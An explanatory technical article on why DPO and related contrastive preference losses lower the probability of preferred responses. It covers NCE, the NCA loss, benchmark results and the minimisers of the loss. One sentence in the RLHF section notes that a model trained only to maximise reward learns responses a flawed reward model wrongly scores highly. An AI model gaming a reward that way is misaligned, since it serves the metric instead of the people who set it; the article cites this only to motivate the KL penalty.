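# Why contrastive preference objectives can lower the probability of preferred responses

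## What is likelihood displacement?

Likelihood displacement is an unintended effect of training language models on human preferences, in which the model becomes less likely to produce the responses people preferred, even though the training seems to be working. It occurs in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, and in several related methods. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses. Often the gap widens because the rejected response's probability falls faster than the preferred one's, not because the preferred one's rises as expected.

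### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

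Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Papers in this area also call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Multiplying many numbers below one quickly gives a very small result. If each token of a 200-token response has probability 0.5, the response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the same response has a log-probability of about −139. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer zero mean the response is more likely. A drop of one unit makes a response about 2.7 times less likely.

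Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example responses and minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on them, which raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. The SFT loss has no term for bad answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran SFT on correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found that the log-probability of incorrect solutions also rose, staying close to that of the correct ones. An obvious next step is to try a method that also lowers the probability of a rejected response.

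### From a reward to the DPO loss

The older way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The first fits a reward model $r(x, y)$, a function that scores responses, so that its scores predict which response people prefer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

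$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second stage trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. For each prompt, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the model. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and the constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because reward models make mistakes, and a model trained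 only to maximize reward will learn to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

This problem has an exact solution. Collecting the terms turns the goal into $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

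Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. However, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) got round this by reading the solution backwards. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the steps, solving for the reward gives

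$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the human labels gives the DPO loss:

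$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the preference data. The quantity $\hat r(x, y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive if the response is more likely than under the reference model and negative if it is less likely. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training, which is most of its appeal.

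The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For a single pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$. Training starts from the reference model, so the margin starts at zero and the loss at $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The loss then falls if and only if the margin grows.

The KL-penalised goal depends on every response the model might give, but the DPO loss derived from it depends on only two responses per prompt. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO optimises a relative margin and does not directly constrain the absolute likelihoods of the two responses or how probability spreads over other outputs.

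### Definition and a small example

The name and the standard definition come from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Take a model before training, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{fin}}$, and suppose that training reduced the preference loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement occurred if the mean log-probability of the preferred responses is lower afterwards:

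$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

The same test applies to a single pair. If the DPO loss on that pair fell and the preferred response lost log-probability, the rejected response must have lost more, because the loss falls only when the margin between the two grows.

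Displacement differs from failed training because it requires the loss to fall. It also differs from a failure to rank the two responses correctly. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the preferred response often remained the more probable one even as both declined. The effect also extends beyond the logistic form of DPO. Their analysis covers a family of losses that depend on the model only through the difference between the two log-probabilities. IPO, for example, penalises the squared distance of that difference from a target, and SLiC stops training the model to increase the difference once it passes a threshold.

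A toy case with $\beta = 1$ makes the definition concrete. Suppose that the reference model gives probability 0.10 to the preferred response, 0.10 to the rejected response, and 0.80 to all other responses together. Here are two places where training might end up:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Implicit reward, preferred | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
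| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.405 | −0.693 | 1.099 | 0.288 |
| Outcome B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 | −3.507 | −4.605 | 1.099 | 0.288 |

In both outcomes the preferred response ends up three times as likely as the rejected one. The two responses started with equal probability, so the margin is $\log 3$, $\sigma(\log 3)$ is 3/4, and the loss is $-\log(3/4) = 0.288$. Outcome A is what most people have in mind when they collect preference data. In outcome B, the model used to give the preferred response one time in ten and now gives it three times in a thousand, and nearly everything it writes is text that no annotator compared. Only outcome B is displacement, but the loss is the same because it does not change when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. A developer therefore cannot tell the outcomes apart from the loss and the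 margin alone, and also has to track the log-probability of the preferred responses.

Real runs often look more like B than A, at least in direction. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, as it trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. Between the first pass through the data and the thousandth, the mean log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. The gap between them, which the loss is meant to widen, grew from 11.7 to 128.6, even though the typical preferred response became about $10^{26}$ times less likely. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would run in practice, so the size of the drop shouldn't be taken as typical.

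Preferred responses also lose probability in shorter runs on larger models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten randomly chosen preferred responses through four passes of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and all ten lost probability steadily. The drop also occurs on held-out test pairs, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected responses were much less likely after DPO than before.

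### The first reports

Several accounts of the effect appeared in early 2024, before it had a settled name, with conflicting explanations of its cause. Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, where only a few changes turn one response into the other. They showed in controlled settings that training on such pairs can lower the probability of the preferred response.

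Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that the drop is what one should expect. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. It starts at zero and becomes negative once the model changes at all. Developers commonly build the reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses alone. If that makes the preferred responses resemble typical samples from the reference model, their implicit reward must fall on average. In a test on the Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred responses declined when SFT came first. Without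 SFT, they showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

The identity is sound, but it applies to the preferred responses only to the extent that the reference model reproduces their distribution. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, objected that typical training pipelines don't meet this condition and that preferred responses often lose probability. They attributed this to the amount of data relative to model capacity, the choice of reference model, and the similarity of the two responses. In a small artificial problem, a contrastive loss raised the probability of preferred responses when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. With full-size data, the result depended on the setting. Both responses lost probability when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter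 Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, but when they trained the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred response gained probability and only the rejected one lost it. Their explanation was that UltraFeedback pairs come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and so differ more in meaning. These results show that displacement is common but not inevitable. They don't show which difference between the two full-size runs mattered, because the model, the data and the starting point all changed.

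Pang and colleagues observed the effect in practice but offered no theory of it. They trained Llama-2-70b-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with correct solutions as the preferred responses and wrong ones as the rejected. Under standard DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell, and it fell further if the model had first been trained on them with SFT. Accuracy was 61.8% without that SFT step and 60.3% with it, both below the 63.5% from plain SFT on human-written solutions. They suspected that the falling probabilities were part of the reason for the lower accuracy.

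Razin and colleagues later produced displacement while training on a single prompt with one-token responses, in models of up to eight billion parameters, with and without SFT beforehand. Dataset size, response length and the SFT stage are therefore not necessary causes, and limited capacity probably isn't either. Similarity between the two responses has held up better as an explanation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several groups have named it as the cause, although they measured similarity in different ways.

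When the probability of the preferred response falls, for whatever reason, the total probability of the other responses must rise by the same amount, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. In outcome B, the two compared responses lost 0.196 in total, and the remaining responses gained 0.196. With real responses, this shift is easier to follow token by token, because the probability of a whole response is so small that losing it looks negligible (a log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability near $10^{-107}$). The next-token probabilities at each position also sum to one, so when the model gives less probability to the token that would continue the preferred response, other tokens at that position become more likely, and more of the sampled answers branch off there into different text. The DPO loss has no term that controls whether that text is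 as good as the preferred response or much worse.

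## What does noise-contrastive estimation explain about it?

DPO gives outcomes A and B the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Statisticians had already found this property in noise-contrastive methods, which fit a model by comparing data with noise. Some of these methods determine the absolute size of the model's scores, but DPO is a special case of one that determines only the differences between scores.

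### Telling data from noise

Many statistical models give every possible observation a score but not a probability. To turn the scores into probabilities, we exponentiate them and divide by their sum over all possible observations. This sum, called the normalising constant, often has too many terms to compute. The $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO is one such constant. We can't treat the constant as one more parameter and fit it by maximum likelihood, because if the model is $\log p(y) = s(y) + c$ with $c$ free, the likelihood of the data grows without limit as $c$ grows.

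Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, gets round this by changing the task. Mix samples of data with an equal number of samples from a noise distribution $p_n$ whose density is known, and train a classifier to tell, for one sample at a time, which source it came from. If $p_d$ is the distribution of the data, the correct probability that a sample $y$ is data is

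$$\frac{p_d(y)}{p_d(y) + p_n(y)} = \sigma\big(\log p_d(y) - \log p_n(y)\big)$$

The classifier therefore uses $s(y) + c - \log p_n(y)$ as its input to $\sigma$, and training adjusts $c$ along with the other parameters. If three quarters of the samples at some value $y$ are data, then $p_d(y)$ is three times $p_n(y)$. Since $p_n(y)$ is known, this gives the actual value of $p_d(y)$. Raising $c$ can no longer improve the fit indefinitely, because it makes the classifier mistake more of the noise for data.

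Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the only optimum is the true log-density. This optimum is correctly normalised, although nothing in the training requires it to be. The proof assumes that the noise has some probability wherever the data do, because the method cannot recover the density where there is no noise to compare with.

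### Ranking within a group

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, wanted useful internal representations of speech, images and text, and had no need for probabilities. Their loss, InfoNCE, takes a context $x$ and a group of $N$ samples, one from the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$ and the rest from a background distribution $p(y)$. It trains a positive score $f$ to pick out the true one:

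$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x, y_{\text{true}})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x, y_j)}\right]$$

The best $f$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, whatever the size of the group. It is determined only up to a positive factor that can depend on $x$, because such a factor multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. The logarithm of the score can therefore shift by a different constant for each context. This did no harm in the original application, which trained the network for its internal vectors rather than its scores.

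In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) worked out when the missing constants matter for models of the form $p(y \mid x) = e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$, which have a separate normalising constant for every input. In language modelling the input is the preceding text, so the number of constants grows exponentially with the length of the context. Ma and Collins asked which version of NCE is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true distribution as the training data grow.

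The ranking version, which has the same form as InfoNCE, is consistent with any number of noise samples per example, even one. It requires only that some parameter setting gives the right distribution after division by $Z(x)$. The binary version, which classifies one sample at a time, also requires $Z(x)$ to be the same for every input. Otherwise it can converge to the wrong distribution. Mnih and Teh used the binary version for language models in 2012, treating $\log Z(x)$ as zero for every input because that worked in practice. Ma and Collins pointed out that Mnih and Teh had not justified this choice.

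The ranking version tolerates free constants because its user computes $Z(x)$ at the end and divides by it. That isn't a reason to prefer ranking losses here, because a modern language model meets the stronger assumption anyway. The softmax function at its output makes the next-token probabilities sum to one, so $Z(x) = 1$ for every prompt. With enough data, both versions should find the same model.

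### DPO as a ranking loss

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, connected these methods to preference training. Suppose that each prompt has $K$ candidate responses, one sampled from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and the others from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)/\alpha}}$$

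Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which was $\beta$ in the previous section's RLHF goal. Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ for the scale of the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The two sides are equal because $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}} = e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels.

If the rewards are known, for instance as ratings from human annotators or a stronger model, the right-hand side is a set of target probabilities. The model's implicit rewards supply the predictions, and the InfoNCA loss (the A stands for alignment) is the cross-entropy between the two:

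$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)/\alpha}} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

Take two responses with rewards of 8 and 7. At $\alpha = 1$ the targets are 0.73 and 0.27, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ they are 0.99995 and 0.00005. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the whole target goes to the better response and the size of the reward gap stops mattering. With $K = 2$, what remains is

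$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)} + e^{\hat r(x,y^-)}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

which is the DPO loss, reached without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the optimum of InfoNCA is $\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y)/\alpha + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. They conjectured that this freedom is the main cause of the falling likelihoods. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give the same explanation in *Cal-DPO*.

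The derivation assumes that the candidates come from $\pi^*$ and the reference model, but in UltraFeedback, the main dataset in these experiments, the four responses to each prompt come from various language models.

### A loss that fixes the constant

If ranking is the trouble, the natural alternative is the original NCE task, with one response at a time. A response comes from either $\pi^*$ or the reference model, with even odds, and the classifier has to tell which. The probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is $\sigma\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the model's estimate of it is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y))$. No second response appears in the formula, so nothing cancels. The resulting loss, NCA, is

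$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)/\alpha}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)\big) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term pulls the implicit reward of a response up, in proportion to its target. The second term pulls every implicit reward down with equal weight. With unlimited data, the optimum is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha} - \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y')/\alpha}\right]$$

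so a specific number has replaced $C(x)$. The optimum is self-normalised, meaning that $e^{\hat r}$ averages to one over the reference model's responses. The response with the highest reward is at least as good as the average, so its implicit reward cannot be negative. At this optimum, the best response is no less likely than it was under the reference model.

For a preference pair, with $K = 2$ and $\alpha \to 0$, the loss becomes

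$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r^+) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-\hat r^+) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-\hat r^-)$$

where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Here it is on the toy example from the previous section, with $\beta = 1$. The last two columns give the size of the loss's derivative with respect to each implicit reward, which is how hard NCA pushes on each response.

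| | $\hat r^+$ | $\hat r^-$ | DPO loss | NCA loss | NCA's upward push on preferred | NCA's downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome A | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Outcome B | −3.507 | −4.605 | 0.29 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

Outcome A has a lower NCA loss than the starting model, and outcome B has a much higher one, so a run that lowers this loss on the pair can't end at B.

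At the start, though, the two methods push in the same direction. NCA's pushes on the two responses are equal and opposite, like DPO's, but half the size (DPO's are 0.5 each). If the first DPO step on a pair lowers the probability of the preferred response, a small enough first NCA step will lower it too. The methods diverge only after that probability has begun to fall. In outcome B, DPO still pushes equally on both responses, with a strength of 0.25, while almost all of NCA's push goes toward raising the preferred response. NCA therefore counteracts a fall in the preferred response's probability but doesn't guarantee that it never falls.

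The upward push on the preferred response also falls to zero at $\hat r^+ = \log 2$ and reverses above it. With $\beta = 1$, the target for pairwise NCA is therefore to double the preferred response's probability, while the rejected response is pushed down without limit. A smaller $\beta$ raises the target, to a gain of 6.9 units of log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ and 69 at $\beta = 0.01$.

### Do the likelihoods and the answers improve?

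As the theory predicts, the likelihood of preferred responses fell during training under DPO and InfoNCA and rose under NCA. Chen and colleagues found this both on preference pairs and on responses with explicit rewards. Since the methods used the same data and the same implicit reward, this is good evidence that the form of the loss matters.

The gains in mathematics were large for the smaller of two models. They trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B for one pass over a mixture of UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and UltraFeedback. They then tested both on eight benchmarks, some of which appear here as percentages:

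| Model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 |
| | SVAMP (school mathematics) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 |
| | HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| | Average of eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | GSM-Plus | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| | SVAMP | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| | HumanEval | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| | Average of eight | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

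NCA's advantage over DPO varied by task and model. For Mistral-7B, nearly all of its ten-point average lead came from three sets of school word problems (the two in the table and ASDiv), and on HumanEval NCA did worse than both DPO and no preference training. For Mixtral-8×7B, DPO hurt performance substantially, while NCA mostly avoided this and ended 1.6 points above the starting model. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping the preferred response's probability high matters most when that response is the correct solution and good solutions are rare. This fits the results, but they didn't test it separately from the other differences between the losses.

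The advantage disappears on chat. Using all four rated responses per prompt in UltraFeedback, InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, and NCA scored 7.52. DPO, using two responses per prompt, scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's, InfoNCA scored 92.35%, NCA 90.31% and DPO 90.60%. Human raters preferred NCA to DPO 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA to DPO 56.9% of the time. So InfoNCA, which lets the preferred likelihood fall, did slightly better than NCA on both automatic benchmarks and slightly worse with human raters. DPO also collapsed at some of the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values tested, while NCA didn't collapse at any.

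In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) later trained three models with a range of methods, including NCA and DPO, and measured win rates against GPT-4's answers on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. NCA's average was below DPO's in all six comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, NCA won 20.5% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 53.4% on Arena-Hard, while DPO won 33.7% and 60.3%. On Mistral-7B, the DPO results varied so much between random seeds that the gap means little. NCA keeps preferred responses likely, but in this setup that didn't make it better than DPO at chat.

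Speech generation offers an independent check, because some text-to-speech systems produce audio as a sequence of tokens, much as language models produce text. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained one such model, CosyVoice, with human recordings as the preferred responses and the model's own output as the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, none of the human test recordings gained likelihood under DPO, and 96% did under NCA. The word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, was 3.87% before training, 4.59% after DPO and 3.76% after NCA. At $\beta = 0.01$, the word error rate was 29.78% after DPO and 3.67% after NCA.

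They then replaced the human recordings with speech from a stronger synthesiser, and higher likelihood no longer went with better quality. DPO still lowered the likelihood of the preferred speech and NCA still raised it, but DPO now had the lower error rate, 3.27% against 3.62%. NCA therefore has the same effect on likelihood in a second field, with different data and a different kind of model, but its effect on quality depends on the task.

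### Why a normalised model still has a free constant

This account is puzzling because InfoNCA leaves $C(x)$ free, but a language model's probabilities must sum to one, which alone determines $C(x)$. It is therefore impossible to add a constant to the log-probability of every response. Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA and NCA both lead to $\pi^*$ with unlimited data, so the free constant makes no difference to the final policy. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the normalising constant of a softmax model is always one, but the DPO loss contains no term for it, and each prompt comes with a single pair of responses.

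The contrastive-divergence paper shows where the constant gets lost. Fitting a model to the preferred response by maximum likelihood means minimising

$$-\hat r(x,y^+) + \log Z_\theta(x), \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)}$$

taking the reference model as the source of noise. The sum is over every response, so one has to estimate it from samples. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* shows that estimating it from the preferred response and a single noise sample, $\hat Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{\hat r^+} + e^{\hat r^-}\big)$, gives the DPO loss, apart from a constant $\log 2$. On this reading the rejected response is a sample for estimating the normalising constant.

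In the toy example, the estimate of the normalizing constant can be far from the true value. With $\beta = 1$, $e^{\hat r}$ is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the true $Z_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the model's probabilities, which is 1 in both outcomes. In outcome A the estimate is $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, which is correct. In outcome B it is $(0.03 + 0.01)/2 = 0.02$, which is too small by a factor of 50. The log-probability of the preferred response is 3.9 lower in outcome B than in outcome A, but the logarithm of the estimated constant is also 3.9 lower, so the loss is the same. With the true constant, the objective would be $-\hat r(x,y^+)$, which for $\beta = 1$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, up to a constant, and cannot fall while that response becomes less likely.

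Ma and Collins proved that one noise sample per example is enough when examples are plentiful, so having only one isn't the whole problem. Gutmann and Hyvärinen found that, for a normalised model and noise that resembles the data, one noise sample per data point only doubles the variance of the estimate relative to maximum likelihood. Both results concern repeated sampling from the same distributions. In preference data, a prompt typically appears only once, with one preferred and one rejected response. All other responses to that prompt appear as neither data nor noise, so only what the model learns from other prompts affects them.

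If a poor estimate of the constant is the cause, better rejected samples should help. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* tests this with MC-PO, which picks a rejected response at random from several candidates, favouring those with high implicit rewards under the current model because they contribute most to $Z_\theta(x)$. Ordinary DPO chooses without this weighting. With Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, MC-PO raised the win rate over DPO from 60.3% to 63.8% on Arena-Hard and from 33.7% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With three rejected responses at once, the Arena-Hard win rate rose to 66.2% using MC-PO's weighting, but only to 61.2% without it. Training took about 30% longer. The gains are modest, and win rates are only indirect evidence about likelihoods, but the results are in the direction the theory predicts.

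NCA is also limited by the shortage of samples. It controls the implicit rewards of the two responses in the pair, but has no more information than DPO about the other responses. In the toy example this happens to be enough. The two responses start at 0.10 each, NCA's target is 0.20 for the preferred response and zero for the rejected one, and the other responses keep their 0.80. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the preferred response 0.01, the rejected response 0.50 and everything else 0.49. NCA's target is then 0.02 for the preferred response, zero for the rejected one and 0.98 for everything else. The preferred response's probability doubles, so this isn't displacement, but nearly half of the total probability still moves to responses that nobody compared.

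## Which policies minimise the loss when only two responses are seen?

Displacement could come from the DPO loss itself or from how gradient descent minimises it. It therefore helps to ask which models minimise the loss before asking how training arrives at one of them.

### What the loss leaves open

Outcomes A and B have the same loss because an equal shift in both log-probabilities cancels. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. The size of the gradient ignores the common level too. For one pair, the gradient is

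$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \nabla_\theta \big(\ell^+ - \ell^-\big)$$

where $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.25 at a margin of $\log 3$ and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It doesn't depend on the absolute probabilities, so once a pair has a wide margin, it has almost no influence on the model, even if both responses have become extremely unlikely.

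*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. The prompt asks how many minutes a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses reach the correct answer, 12, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the margin would be about 29 and the factor scaling the gradient about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, so further training on this pair would do almost nothing to make the preferred response more likely again.

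Guo and colleagues suggest that this is how the probabilities fall in practice. After SFT, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so their probabilities can drop a lot. Further training erodes these high probabilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and the loss doesn't raise them again if the margin between the two responses is wide. This is plausible, but they don't test the forgetting separately.

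*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports whether preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data later recovered. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries, 99.63% of these responses lost more probability in each of the next three passes. With the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, only 35.57% did, so most regained some probability at some point, although the loss function doesn't require it.

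### A whole family of minimisers

Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer the first response in the toy pair. With $\beta = 1$, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, where the model also predicts a 3/4 preference for the first response. Outcomes A and B both have that margin, so both minimise the loss exactly, and more labels for the same pair wouldn't distinguish them.

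Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if, for each prompt, we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common positive factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. A factor of 0.02 turns outcome A into outcome B. A factor just under 5 would give the two compared responses nearly all the probability.

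Real datasets usually have one label per pair, which adds a second problem. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, pointed out that DPO behaves badly when one response always wins, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restates the argument. The Bradley–Terry model can only produce a preference of 100% if the difference in reward is infinite, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. With one label per pair, the recorded preference is always 100%, even when people would disagree. If 60% of people would choose $y^+$, the true difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, but the difference that best fits one recorded choice is infinite.

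Fisch and colleagues then characterise the minimisers for the case where no response occurs in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. A policy is a global minimiser if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero, even if that probability is only $10^{-12}$. A softmax model can't reach zero exactly, so it can only approach such a policy. Raising $\beta$ affects how quickly the optimiser approaches a degenerate solution but doesn't remove that solution.

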